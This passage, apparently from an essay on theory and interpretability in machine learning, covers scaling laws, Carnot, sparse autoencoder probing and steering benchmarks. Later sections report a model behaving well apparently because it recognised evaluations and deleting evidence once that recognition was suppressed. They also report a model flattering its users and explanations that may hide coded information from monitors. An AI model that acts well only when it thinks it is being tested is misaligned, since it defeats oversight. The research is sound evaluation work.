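A more common complaint is that theory has made little difference to the people who build leading systems. Simon and colleagues largely agree, writing that developers still rely on methods found mainly by trial and error. But they answer that theories of small parts of the process are already useful, that sciences usually take decades to develop, and that technology has often come before the theory of it.

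Their best examples of usefulness support them only partly. Scaling laws guide practice, and Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a framework based on scaling for decisions about a model's initial training. But researchers discovered these laws by measuring losses, not by deriving them from a theory. μP did come from theory, though an engineer might have found the same rules by experiment, or with a toy network like the one above. That possibility doesn't make μP less useful, but it makes this one practical success only modest evidence for the whole programme.

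### Kepler's laws and Newton's

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a fitted power law "does not identify the mechanism by itself". This does not discourage Simon and colleagues, who point out that many physical laws, including Kepler's, began as regularities that scientists explained only later.

Kepler's third law is *T*² = *a*³, where *T* is the length of a planet's year in Earth years and *a* is its average distance from the sun in multiples of the Earth's. Mars is 1.524 times as far from the sun as the Earth is, so its year should last 1.88 Earth years, and it does. Kepler found the exponents from observations and could not correctly explain them.

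Newton could derive Kepler's third law from his own law of gravity. A planet that travels around a circle of radius *r* in time *T* must accelerate towards the centre at 4π²*r*/*T*². Under Newton's law, the sun's pull gives it an acceleration of *GM*/*r*², where *M* is the sun's mass and *G* is a constant. Setting the two equal gives *T*² = 4π²*r*³/(*GM*). The radius is cubed because gravity weakens with the square of the distance. The formula also covers cases that Kepler's law does not. For example, if the sun were four times as heavy and the Earth's orbit were the same size, our year would be half as long.

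Scaling laws are still fitted to data, as Kepler's laws were, rather than derived from a deeper theory. If developers change the training text or the network's design, they usually have to fit the constants again, and no theory can reliably predict the exponents in realistic cases. Some proposed explanations trace the exponents to power laws in the data. Suppose the *k*-th most common pattern in a text has a frequency proportional to 1/*k*^1.35, and a network with *N* weights learns the *N* most common patterns. The patterns it misses then have a total frequency roughly proportional to 1/*N*^0.35, which is close to the size term in the Chinchilla law. If this were right, researchers could predict the exponent from the pattern frequencies without training any models. Simon and colleagues regard such a prediction as the decisive test of any explanation.

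Theorists can already explain much of one law of training. The sharpness of a network's loss measures how quickly its slope changes in the direction where it curves most. When each training step uses all the data, sharpness typically rises to about 2/*η*, where *η* is the learning rate, and then stays there. If a weight is a distance *x* from its best value in a direction with sharpness *s*, one step moves it to (1 − *ηs*)*x*. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a sharpness of 150, an *x* of 1 becomes −0.5, so the weight overshoots but gets closer. With a sharpness of 250, it becomes −1.5 and then 2.25. These growing swings push the network towards flatter regions, which brings the sharpness back down to about 2/*η*, or 200. The 2 comes from this calculation rather than from fitting a curve, but nobody has fully explained why sharpness rises.

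Even an unexplained scaling law identifies causes of a model's loss, whereas a barometer only predicts the weather. Training on more text lowers the loss by about the amount the law predicts, so the law can explain why one model has a lower loss than another that was otherwise trained in the same way. It does not explain why loss depends on size and text with those particular exponents.

An instrumentalist could say that Newton's theory is better than Kepler's only because it predicts more, including comets and tides. But Newton's theory also explained the orbits, even though he declined to guess what causes gravity. Learning mechanics could succeed in the same way, by deriving the exponents from facts about data and training.

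## The argument that a theory must let one build or control something

Developers value scaling laws because the forecasts help them decide what to train, and they value μP because it saves them trial runs. Some people go further and hold that nobody understands a system unless they can build it or at least change its behavior.

### Dretske's recipe

The best-known version of this argument is the title of Fred Dretske's 1994 philosophical essay, *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works*. Dretske immediately qualified the title, since someone may understand a machine but lack the money, materials or strength to make one. He required only that they know how one is put together. He claimed that this knowledge is necessary for understanding, but not that it is sufficient. His son once assembled a television from a kit by following the instructions, and still had no idea how televisions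 work.

In a longer extract in the course notes *Robot Intentionality III*, Dretske wanted a recipe that starts from parts the builder already understands, none of which has the ability the recipe is meant to produce. As a boy he tried to make fudge by melting fudge, which could not have taught him how to make it. He concluded that a recipe for thought can't include anyone's interpretation of the system, because interpreters already think. This challenges interpretationism, though Dennett could reply that the patterns he calls beliefs exist whether or not anyone notices them.

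The argument depends heavily on what counts as a recipe. The developers of a language model understand its network design, large body of training text and training procedure fairly well. They can use these to produce a model, but they don't know how its finished weights work together, much as a gardener can grow beans without knowing any botany. The text was also written by people who think, so Dretske might have suspected the developers of using thought as an ingredient in a recipe for thought. By his standard, they can make a language model and still not know how it works.

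### Electrons as tools

Ian Hacking based a similar argument on control. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), he wrote that once physicists can use the electron to manipulate other parts of nature systematically, it "has ceased to be something hypothetical, something inferred". He had never thought much about scientific realism until a friend told him about an experiment on a tiny ball of niobium, a story retold in the London Review of Books' review of the book. The physicists were looking for particles with a third of an electron's charge, and they adjusted the charge on the ball by spraying it with electrons or with positrons, the electron's positive counterparts. Hacking decided that "if you can spray them then they are real".

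Hacking argued that being able to use electrons is a reason to believe they exist, but not to believe a full theory of them. He thought experimenters needed only a few "home truths" about electrons, such as their mass and charge.

Gelfert (2003), in *Manipulative success and the unreal*, reports Dudley Shapere's objection that astronomers have good evidence for many things they can never use as tools. Miller, in *What is Hacking's Argument for Entity Realism?*, cites two further doubts from the philosopher Martin Carrier. Scientists sometimes know how to produce an effect without fully understanding its causes, and they may not know what would happen if the background conditions changed. AI researchers call the second problem distribution shift, a change between the cases used to develop a method and the cases it is later applied to.

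Gelfert's own objection is that people can manipulate things that do not exist. In 1947, John Bardeen and Walter Brattain were trying to build an amplifier by sending electrons from a metal contact into a semiconductor. When they misplaced a contact, the device worked, but only with the voltage reversed. It behaved as though positive particles were entering the material, although only electrons can move through it. Where an electron is missing, nothing cancels the positive charge of the fixed atoms. When a neighbouring electron fills the gap, it leaves a new gap behind, so the positive charge seems to move. Physicists call the gap a hole. Engineers inject holes into transistors and control currents with them, so by Hacking's slogan holes should be as real as electrons.

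Sidzińska argues in *A Pragmatist Interpretation and Defense of Entity Realism* that Hacking can withstand this objection if we read him as a pragmatist about knowledge. One could also call a hole a real pattern in Dennett's sense, but an engineer who took holes for particles would still be wrong about what they are, even though her transistors would work just as well. Successful control is good evidence that people are acting on something that has effects, but much weaker evidence that they have described it correctly.

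### Whether the theory helped

People can also build or control things without a theory. Davis Baird's *Thing Knowledge* describes Thomas Davenport, a Vermont blacksmith with little schooling and no training in electromagnetism. After seeing a demonstration of an electromagnet, he built an electric motor that could power a printing press, and he patented it in 1837.

Building and control don't always go together. A driver can control a car that she could not build, and a company can build a language model that it can't stop from flattering its users. Success at either counts in favour of a theory only if the person or company would have done worse without the theory. The engineering test therefore needs to compare the theory's results with those of the simplest rival method. If the theory did help, the comparison still doesn't show which part of it helped.

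### Steam engines and caloric

Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, and James Watt patented an important improvement in 1769. When Sadi Carnot founded thermodynamics in 1824 with *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire*, he described the steam engine as "everywhere so well known". Earlier engineers had some science to draw on. Experimenters had demonstrated atmospheric pressure in the seventeenth century, and this pressure pushed down the piston in Newcomen's engine when steam condensed beneath it. But before Carnot, nobody had a general theory of how much work an engine could get from heat.

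Carnot imagined an engine that takes heat from a hot body, gives heat to a cold one and returns to its starting state. *Reflections of Sadi Carnot* (2025) explains that in his ideal cycle the ratio of work to heat depends only on the two temperatures. In modern terms, the largest share of the heat that any engine can turn into work, whether it uses steam, air or anything else, is 1 − *T*c/*T*h, where *T*c and *T*h are the cold and hot temperatures measured from absolute zero. With a boiler at 100°C (373 kelvin) and a condenser at 30°C (303 kelvin), the limit is about 19%. Heating the boiler to 160°C raises the limit to 30%.

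The ideal engine is reversible, which means that running it backwards would return the heat to the hot body using the same amount of work. Norton (2022), in *How analogy helped create the new science of thermodynamics*, points out that this idea is contradictory if taken strictly, because the engine would have to stay in perfect balance while also changing.

Carnot also believed that heat was caloric, the non-existent fluid on Laudan's list. He thought caloric produced work by flowing from a hot body to a cold one without being used up, as water does when it turns a mill wheel. *Age of Invention Counting Caloric* stresses that he based all his results on this theory.

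His central proof used the false theory. Suppose a reversible engine takes in 100 units of heat and does 20 units of work, and an inventor claims that his engine does 25 units of work with the same heat. If the inventor's engine runs forwards, 20 of its 25 units can drive the reversible engine backwards.

| | If heat is conserved, as Carnot thought | If work uses up heat |
|---|---|---|
| Hot body | loses 100, regains 100 | loses 100, regains 100 |
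| Cold body | gains 100, loses 100 | gains 75, loses 80 |
| Work left over | 5 | 5 |
| Source of that work | nothing | heat from the cold body |

By Carnot's reasoning, the pair would produce work from nothing. He thought this impossible, so he concluded that no engine could be more efficient than a reversible one. In the 1840s, physicists found that producing work uses up heat. Carnot's proof then failed, because the five units would come from the cold body's heat. Around 1850, Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson rescued his conclusion with a new principle. In one version, no engine can do work merely by drawing heat from a single body. Clausius later used Carnot's result to define entropy.

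Carnot's proof used the conservation of caloric as a premise, which is awkward for realists who defend only the parts of a theory responsible for its success. They can reply that his conclusion didn't need that premise, but nobody knew this in 1824.

Engineers were slow to benefit from Carnot's theory. In the 1890s, Rudolf Diesel set out to build an engine close to Carnot's ideal. He had to abandon much of the plan, but his engine of 1897 turned about 26% of its fuel's energy into work, far more than the steam engines of the time. Anyone who required a theory of heat to produce a better engine within ten years would have rejected Carnot's.

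### Machine learning as alchemy

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi accepted an award at NIPS, the largest conference in machine learning, for work with Benjamin Recht. In his speech, he said that machine learning had become alchemy. He granted that alchemy had worked in metallurgy, dyeing and glass-making, but alchemists had also believed they could turn base metals into gold. He thought alchemy was good enough for photo-sharing software but not for systems that affect health care or public debate.

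One of Rahimi's examples was batch normalisation, which rescales a network's activations during training and usually makes it train faster. Its inventors believed it worked by reducing shifts in the inputs that each layer receives, and Rahimi complained that nobody had shown this. In 2018, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues added random noise to a network with batch normalisation, making those inputs shift more than they do in a network without it. The noisy network still trained better. So engineers had a useful technique whose original explanation was probably wrong.

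Yann LeCun, then director of Facebook's AI research laboratory, objected that it was dangerous to call a very successful field alchemy just because theory hadn't caught up with practice. He said that engineering has nearly always come before theory, as the telescope came before the theory of optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He argued that researchers had neglected neural networks for more than ten years because of the demand for theoretical guarantees.

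LeCun's history is broadly right and a good reply to anyone who thinks engineers should wait for theorists. But Rahimi was asking for simple experiments and theorems that would show why methods work, and Santurkar and colleagues' experiment is a good example. The steam engine also doesn't show that engineers can do without theory forever, since Diesel needed Carnot's theory to design his engine.

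### The demand that interpretability be useful

Interpretability researchers face the opposite complaint, that they study how networks work without improving them. In 2023, Stephen Casper argued that researchers should judge interpretability tools by whether engineers can use them, for example to find flaws deliberately planted in a network. Dan Hendrycks left mechanistic interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved problems in AI safety because he doubted its prospects. In 2025 he argued that it had produced little after years of investment, and that large models are too complex for the kind of explanation its researchers seek.

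Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that engineers who dismiss theory are like structural engineers who see no need for models of wind. He also argues that interpretability has led to improvements. One of his examples is the discovery of induction heads, parts of a transformer that continue repeated patterns, which led to better versions of a rival design. But he counts any careful study of how networks behave as interpretability, including informal trial and error. This broad definition makes his claim easier to defend but gives less support to theories of mechanism.

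Potts concedes that he has no success story in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards its users, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used an account of the model's mechanism to find or fix it. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely first on teams trying to provoke bad behaviour. He would also invest in interpretability, because he expects such tests to fail eventually.

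### Proxy tasks

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and others on Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that they had given up complete reverse-engineering as their main aim. They proposed that researchers measure progress using proxy tasks. A proxy task is an objective task that researchers can attempt now in place of a goal they can't yet test, usually because the goal concerns future systems. It is a good proxy only if success at it would be evidence of progress toward the goal.

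The team drew partly on its own experience with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite another network's activations as a few active components, in the hope that people can interpret each one. In 2024 the team spent months reducing the error in this rewriting, but could not say how useful the reduction was. It learned much more from trying the components on practical tasks, where the results were often poor.

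The DeepMind team's main example of success was Anthropic's testing of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had seemed perfectly behaved, apparently because it recognised the tests. When researchers subtracted from its activations a list of numbers associated with that recognition, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. The DeepMind team acknowledged that the numbers might also have encoded something about misbehaviour, so that subtracting them caused the misbehaviour rather than exposed it, though they thought this unlikely. As with the holes in a transistor, the researchers could control the effect without being sure what the numbers represented.

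The team defines a proxy task broadly enough to include a falsifiable prediction, such as a forecast that a certain intervention will have a certain effect. Predicting the effect of deleting a frequency from the network that adds modulo 113 would qualify, although it helps nobody to build anything. The proposal therefore covers much of the predictive and mechanism tests as well as the engineering test. But the team also wants findings to matter for safety and is sceptical of work on very small networks. It might therefore accept the prediction about the adding network but still consider the work a poor use of researchers' time.

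The team also advised researchers to try the simplest methods first, and to limit open-ended exploration to a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, before checking whether it has led anywhere. One critic asked the team to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing those theories. The team accepted that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries and wanted some of the field to continue it, but thought too many researchers already preferred it. Carnot's career partly supports each side, because he started from a practical problem but his answer had little practical effect for decades.

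### Whether understanding carries over

Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the more ambitious aim of fully understanding how networks work. One of his reasons is that several explanations may fit the same behaviour, especially if a model is hiding its intentions. He compared researchers who test one intervention at a time to programmers who look for a bug by printing out a few values. They learn a little from each attempt and may form a misleading picture, whereas a programmer with a proper debugger can see many mistaken assumptions at once.

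Gao's other reason is that he expects future systems to differ greatly from today's. People can't tell when a safety method will stop working if they don't know why it works, and knowing why gives them a better idea of which changes would break it.

Gao also argued that progress towards complete understanding can be measured. Researchers can replace a model's activations with ones reconstructed from an explanation, or test a circuit (the parts said to produce a behaviour) by causal scrubbing, which swaps activations that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right. The less the model's performance drops, the better the explanation. Gao admitted that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures. He concluded that much progress remains to be measured, but a sceptic could conclude that the aim is out of reach.

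One critic of Gao's position argued that a capable model absorbs more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. The critic also argued that being certain of the answer to even one question would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. If Gao would settle for answers that are more reliable but not certain, the critic said, it is unclear how his aim differs from the pragmatic one.

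Carnot's theory is a good example of understanding that carries over to new cases. It applies to engines that nobody had thought of in 1824 because it leaves out the pistons and valves. A description of the parts of one network may carry over much less well, especially since different training settings can produce different mechanisms for the same sums. The example therefore supports Gao's confidence in understanding, but Carnot's theory is closer to the general laws that Simon and colleagues hope for than to the circuits Gao wants to find.

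### When the measure replaces the goal

Another critic argued in 2026 that work under the pragmatic approach is judged both by what people learn about a model and by whether they improve a chosen measure, and that the second standard will displace the first. Looking inside a model takes a lot of work, and if researchers who do it have to beat rivals who only rewrite the prompt, the projects that survive will be those that do best on the measure, even if nobody learns much from them.

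Nanda's team can answer that a confirmed prediction also counts as success. This is a good answer to the charge that their definition leaves out understanding. But the critic also worries about incentives, because it is easier to compare two projects by how much each reduced deception than by how much each taught people about a model. Whether researchers will neglect understanding is an empirical question, and the critic offered mainly one example. In it, one language model describes another's activations in words, and its developers warn that it may describe things the activations don't contain.

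A proxy can also fail because a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people try hard to improve the measure. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Nanda's team gave the example of a lie detector that catches only open admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now" before it lies.

Suppose a test contains 100 lies, and the model writes an admission before 90 of them. One detector looks for admissions and catches those 90 lies. A second looks for some other sign of lying and catches 60, whether or not the model writes an admission. Researchers who choose by score will pick the first detector. If they then use it on a model that never writes admissions, it will catch no lies, while the second would still have caught 60% of them.

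The team's remedy is to keep looking for ways a proxy could stop tracking its goal, and to change the proxy when it does. This works only if somebody thinks of the right problem in time, and the team offers no general method for noticing when a proxy has failed. Knowing how a tool works can help. Researchers who knew that the first detector relied on admissions could have predicted, before they encountered such a model, that it would fail on one that didn't write them.

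## Interpretability tools tested on practical tasks

An engineering test of an interpretability tool starts with a task that someone could describe without mentioning interpretability, such as spotting harmful requests to a chatbot. Researchers apply the tool, compare it with the simplest method that might do the same job, and repeat the comparison under distribution shift.

If the tool does worse than other methods, the theory behind it may be wrong about how networks represent things. But the tool may also be a poor application of a correct theory, or even a perfect tool might have no advantage on that task. Researchers can't tell which from the score alone, and they have drawn different conclusions from the same results.

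### Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

Real activations are lists of thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how the methods work. Suppose the average activation at some layer is (2, 5) for polite texts and (2, 1) for rude ones. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. A probe that ignores the first number and classifies a text as polite whenever the second is above 3 should do well. Researchers find the weights by training the probe on labelled examples.

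A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a network's activations while it runs, to change its behaviour. Subtracting the average activations on rude text from the average on polite text gives the difference in means, here (0, 4). If the network uses this direction to set its tone, adding half of it, (0, 2), should make the output more polite.

Both methods require someone to choose a concept and collect examples of it. A sparse autoencoder needs neither. It turns an activation *h* into a much longer list of numbers *z*, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation as

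*ĥ* = *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is one component's direction, and each *z* is how active that component is. Training makes *ĥ* close to *h* while keeping the number of active components small. The underlying theory is that a network represents each concept as a direction, and only a few concepts apply to any one text. If so, the activation for a French recipe might be mostly a "French" direction plus a "cooking" direction, and the autoencoder should find both. To label a component, researchers usually show another language model the texts on which the component is most active. They can then use the component's activity as a probe or its direction as a steering vector.

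### Classifying text on 113 tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. They ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with about 9 billion weights, and trained probes on its activations. The sparse autoencoder probes used only the 16 or 128 components that differed most between the yes and no examples. The researchers expected these probes to do well when data were scarce or unreliable, because a probe limited to a few meaningful components should be less likely to learn chance patterns in the training set.

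They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random yes example above a random no example. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. They then compared two imaginary practitioners, one choosing among five standard methods and the other among those five plus a sparse autoencoder probe. Each picks the method that does best on one set of held-out examples, and that method is then scored on another set.

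With up to 1,024 training examples per task, the second practitioner chose a sparse autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse overall. An extra option can hurt because luck may help a weaker method score best on the examples used to choose between methods.

Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, making one answer much rarer than the other, and flipping up to half of the labels. None of these changes gave the sparse autoencoder probes an advantage on average. They also tested the probes under distribution shift, for example on text in another language or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. There, the probes often did worse than logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe.

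The components' labels gave one clue to the cause. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", one of the eight main components responded to mentions of living rooms and another to materials for scientific experiments. The researchers had a language model rank the components by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant one raised the AUC on shifted text by 0.024 on this task and by 0.052 on a task about logical entailment. So these probes had picked up some irrelevant patterns, which the researchers had hoped sparse autoencoders would prevent.

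The components were better at revealing problems in the datasets, such as wrong labels, but simpler methods found similar problems. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that the researchers repeatedly got promising early results, then looked hard for a stronger baseline and saw the improvement disappear.

### Detecting harmful requests

A Google DeepMind team reached a similar result in 2025 on a more clearly practical task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for harmful help, including requests that used jailbreaks, text meant to get a model to do what it would normally refuse. They also wrote harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as one that asked the model only to count the words in a dangerous request. To test the probes on shifted data, they used different datasets, jailbreaks and disguises.

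An ordinary linear probe had a nearly perfect AUC of 0.999 on the shifted test. No single sparse autoencoder component could fit even the training data. Probes that used about 20 components could fit it, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the shifted test. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Smith and colleagues compared linear probes trained on real activations with probes trained on the original sparse autoencoder's reconstructions of them. Using the reconstructions lowered AUC by less than 0.001 on the training data but by 0.048 on the shifted test. The autoencoder had therefore discarded information that mattered for unfamiliar cases, which is a fault in the tool whether or not the theory behind it is right.

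The sparse autoencoder did help reveal a flaw in the data. One of the components that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before training any of the final probes. The linear probe therefore benefited from the autoencoder too, so the comparison somewhat understates the autoencoder's value.

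Smith and colleagues concluded that the field had probably invested too much in sparse autoencoders, and they made research on them a lower priority. They based this decision on several negative results and known flaws in the method, but still expected the method to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour.

Sam Marks of Anthropic disagreed about what had failed, arguing that even a sparse autoencoder that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not give better probes. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few concepts, which isn't a claim about sparse autoencoders. He also did not count a linear probe as interpretability when people use it only as a classifier. He thought that if such a probe performs better, people should lower their estimate of how much interpretability is needed in general. A DeepMind author replied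 that harmful intent is a concept people care about, and that such a large gap suggested the autoencoders had not found the right concepts.

Another participant in that discussion pointed out that the model's concept of harm may differ from the labellers'. A sparse autoencoder might therefore capture the model's concept accurately and still score worse than a linear probe, which learns the labellers' concept directly. The commenter suggested testing whether the autoencoder's components predict the model's behaviour, such as when it will refuse, which would be a fairer test of a theory of the model. But a company that wants to block harmful requests needs a detector that matches its own definition of harm, and the linear probe was better for that purpose.

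### Steering against prompting

Classification only requires reading activations. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) also tested whether researchers could use them to change what a model writes. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in a Gemma model with 2 billion weights and two in one with 9 billion. A method had to detect each concept in text, and then make the model include the concept in its answers to unrelated instructions.

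A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but one rated 2, 2 and 0 scores 0. This stops a method from winning by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" whatever the user asks.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (out of 2) |
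|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, component chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, component chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not applicable |

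Prompting, in which a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, was clearly the best way to steer and required no knowledge of the network's internals. A classifier that only counted words detected concepts nearly as well as the best methods, so the detection task was too easy to reveal much about the internals.

The table also shows that a method can be good for prediction but poor for control. The linear probe was one of the best detectors and one of the worst steering methods. Choosing sparse autoencoder components by how well they detected a concept raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. An activation can reliably indicate a concept without having much effect on what the model writes.

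Wu and colleagues took their concepts from the sparse autoencoders' labels. This put the autoencoders at a disadvantage where the labels were wrong, although it might seem to favor them. The automatic labels tended to describe particular words and miss broader ideas, which they thought partly explained the low scores.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) supports that diagnosis. It used a supervised procedure to select and relabel the components, and the sparse autoencoders then steered almost as well as LoRA. This suggests that the original test measured the quality of the labels as much as that of the components. Even so, LoRA scored well below prompting in the original comparison, and part of the appeal of sparse autoencoders is that they need no labelled examples, an advantage lost with a supervised procedure.

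*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data made from known components. According to the conference abstract, three of the four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true components, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. The theory was true of these data by construction, so the fault lay in the tool. Language models may be easier or harder to decompose than artificial data, but the result shows that reconstructing data accurately is poor evidence of having found the right components.

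### Locating a fact and editing it

Researchers had already found a gap between locating something in a network and changing it. In 2022, Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues used a method called causal tracing to look for the places where a language model recalls facts. They gave it a sentence about the Space Needle, for example, and scrambled the activations for the name so that the model no longer answered "Seattle". They then restored the original activations a few at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. They used the results to choose a layer, and changed its weights so that the model gave a different answer.

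In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing does not predict where editing a fact in a model will work best. They could change a fact by editing layers far from the ones that tracing identified. Once they knew which layer was being edited, adding the tracing result barely improved their predictions of whether the edit would succeed.

This result clearly shows that causal tracing fails as a guide to editing, but it is weaker evidence against the claim about where the model recalls the fact. An edit to a later layer might work by overriding what an earlier layer supplies. The finding still removes one argument for the claim, because a successful edit at the traced layer can't confirm that the fact is there if edits work just as well elsewhere.

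Later studies support both halves of that assessment. In 2024, Phillip Guo and colleagues identified the parts of a model that look up facts, rather than the parts whose activations best restore the answer. Edits confined to those parts held up better when the researchers reworded the questions or tried to retrain the model on the removed facts. In 2025, Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch described a case in which optimised edits at randomly chosen places worked as well as retraining the whole model. Knowing a mechanism can therefore help people make a lasting edit, but a successful edit is poor evidence that they have found the mechanism.

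### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

When arguing for proxy tasks, Nanda's team cited an 8% rate of misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports that figure as the top of a range.

The main experiment gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 100 invented scenarios that tempt it to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence. It never did, but in more than 80% of them it wrote that the situation looked like a test. The researchers chose 14 directions that might represent this suspicion. Ten were sparse autoencoder components with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as one describing an AI under test and one describing an AI in an ordinary conversation. The researchers then steered the model away from each direction in turn.

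All 14 interventions made the model mention tests less often. The most effective raised misbehaviour to 8% or 9%, while most of the others produced 1% to 5%, or none. As a control, the researchers steered along ten randomly chosen components at the same strength and saw no misbehaviour, so disturbing the model wasn't enough on its own to cause it.

The exact figure of 8% is unreliable, because a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 15% could easily produce eight cases in 100, and the highest of 14 results tends to overstate the true rate. The effect also depended on the scenario. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, misbehaviour rose to a few percent at most, and in a set about financial crime it stayed at zero. Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests. Even under the most effective steering, the model misbehaved less often than the older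 Claude Sonnet 4 did without steering (about 11%).

The directions may have encoded something about misbehaviour too, as the DeepMind team worried, though Anthropic pointed out that the paired prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour. Steering may also have impaired the model's reasoning. In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual when Claude misbehaves without steering. The comparison with random directions makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because different directions may damage different abilities.

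The audit is still a better case for interpretability than the probing and steering comparisons, because the model had never misbehaved in ordinary testing. It also gives some support to the theory that the model represents "this is a test" in a way that affects its behaviour, though the 14 directions had unequal effects, which suggests that this representation isn't a single direction. In its 2026 assessment of the later Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model is much more likely than its predecessors to mention being tested, and that this awareness has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

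### Describing activations in words

Someone has to interpret a sparse autoencoder's components before they are useful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of components with ordinary text. The method uses two copies of a language model. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, predicts the original activation from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction.

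Accuracy was scored on a scale where always guessing the average activation earns 0 and a perfect result earns 1. The copies were first trained on Claude's summaries of the texts that produced the activations, which brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The explanations helped Anthropic find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In these conversations, the explanations kept mentioning the user's supposed native language well before the model switched to it. The researchers therefore looked for training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer, and they found some.

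In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that. A separate method for tracing causes inside the model supported this interpretation.

The researchers also tested the explanations by intervention. In one case, Claude was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", and the explanation mentioned rabbits. They replaced rabbits with mice throughout the explanation, ran the reconstructor on both versions, and used the difference between the two outputs as a steering vector. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

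Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Claude showed signs of suspecting a test in 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, but in less than 1% of real conversations. Nobody can check directly what the model suspected, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the prediction that making the scenarios more realistic would lower the measured rate, and it did.

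The comparison with baselines is less complete. Auditors who had to discover a motive that researchers had trained into a model succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with explanations from natural language autoencoders, and less than 3% with other interpretability tools. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that on several other evaluations, such as inferring a user's occupation, a language model could probably do well just by reading the original text. They use those scores to compare the autoencoders with one another, and don't claim that the tasks require one.

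Anthropic says the verbaliser takes too much compute to monitor long conversations, because it writes hundreds of tokens about every activation it receives. The more serious limitation is that its explanations can be false. They sometimes mention phrases that aren't in the text. Anyone can catch these errors by checking the text, but false claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to detect. The researchers found that claims were more reliable when they described general themes rather than specific details, or when they recurred over several tokens. They tested this only on claims about the text, so it may not hold for claims about the model's reasoning.

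Training doesn't remove the problem, because it rewards reconstruction rather than truth. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, researchers started training one such system from implausible statements. The system rebuilt activations nearly as well as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations and translating them into French. Accuracy fell only slightly, so the information is unlikely to have been in the exact choice of words, but it could still have been in a code made of meanings. If a verbaliser always wrote about ships when the text concerned law, the reconstructor could learn the connection, and a French translation would still be about ships. This is a good reason to treat the explanations as leads and try to confirm them by other methods, as Anthropic does.

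## Explaining a behaviour by its mechanism, and testing the explanation

A description of a network can help people predict or change what the network does and still be wrong about how it does it. Many philosophers of biology think such a description doesn't explain the behaviour, because explaining a phenomenon means showing how organised parts produce it.

### Parts and what they do

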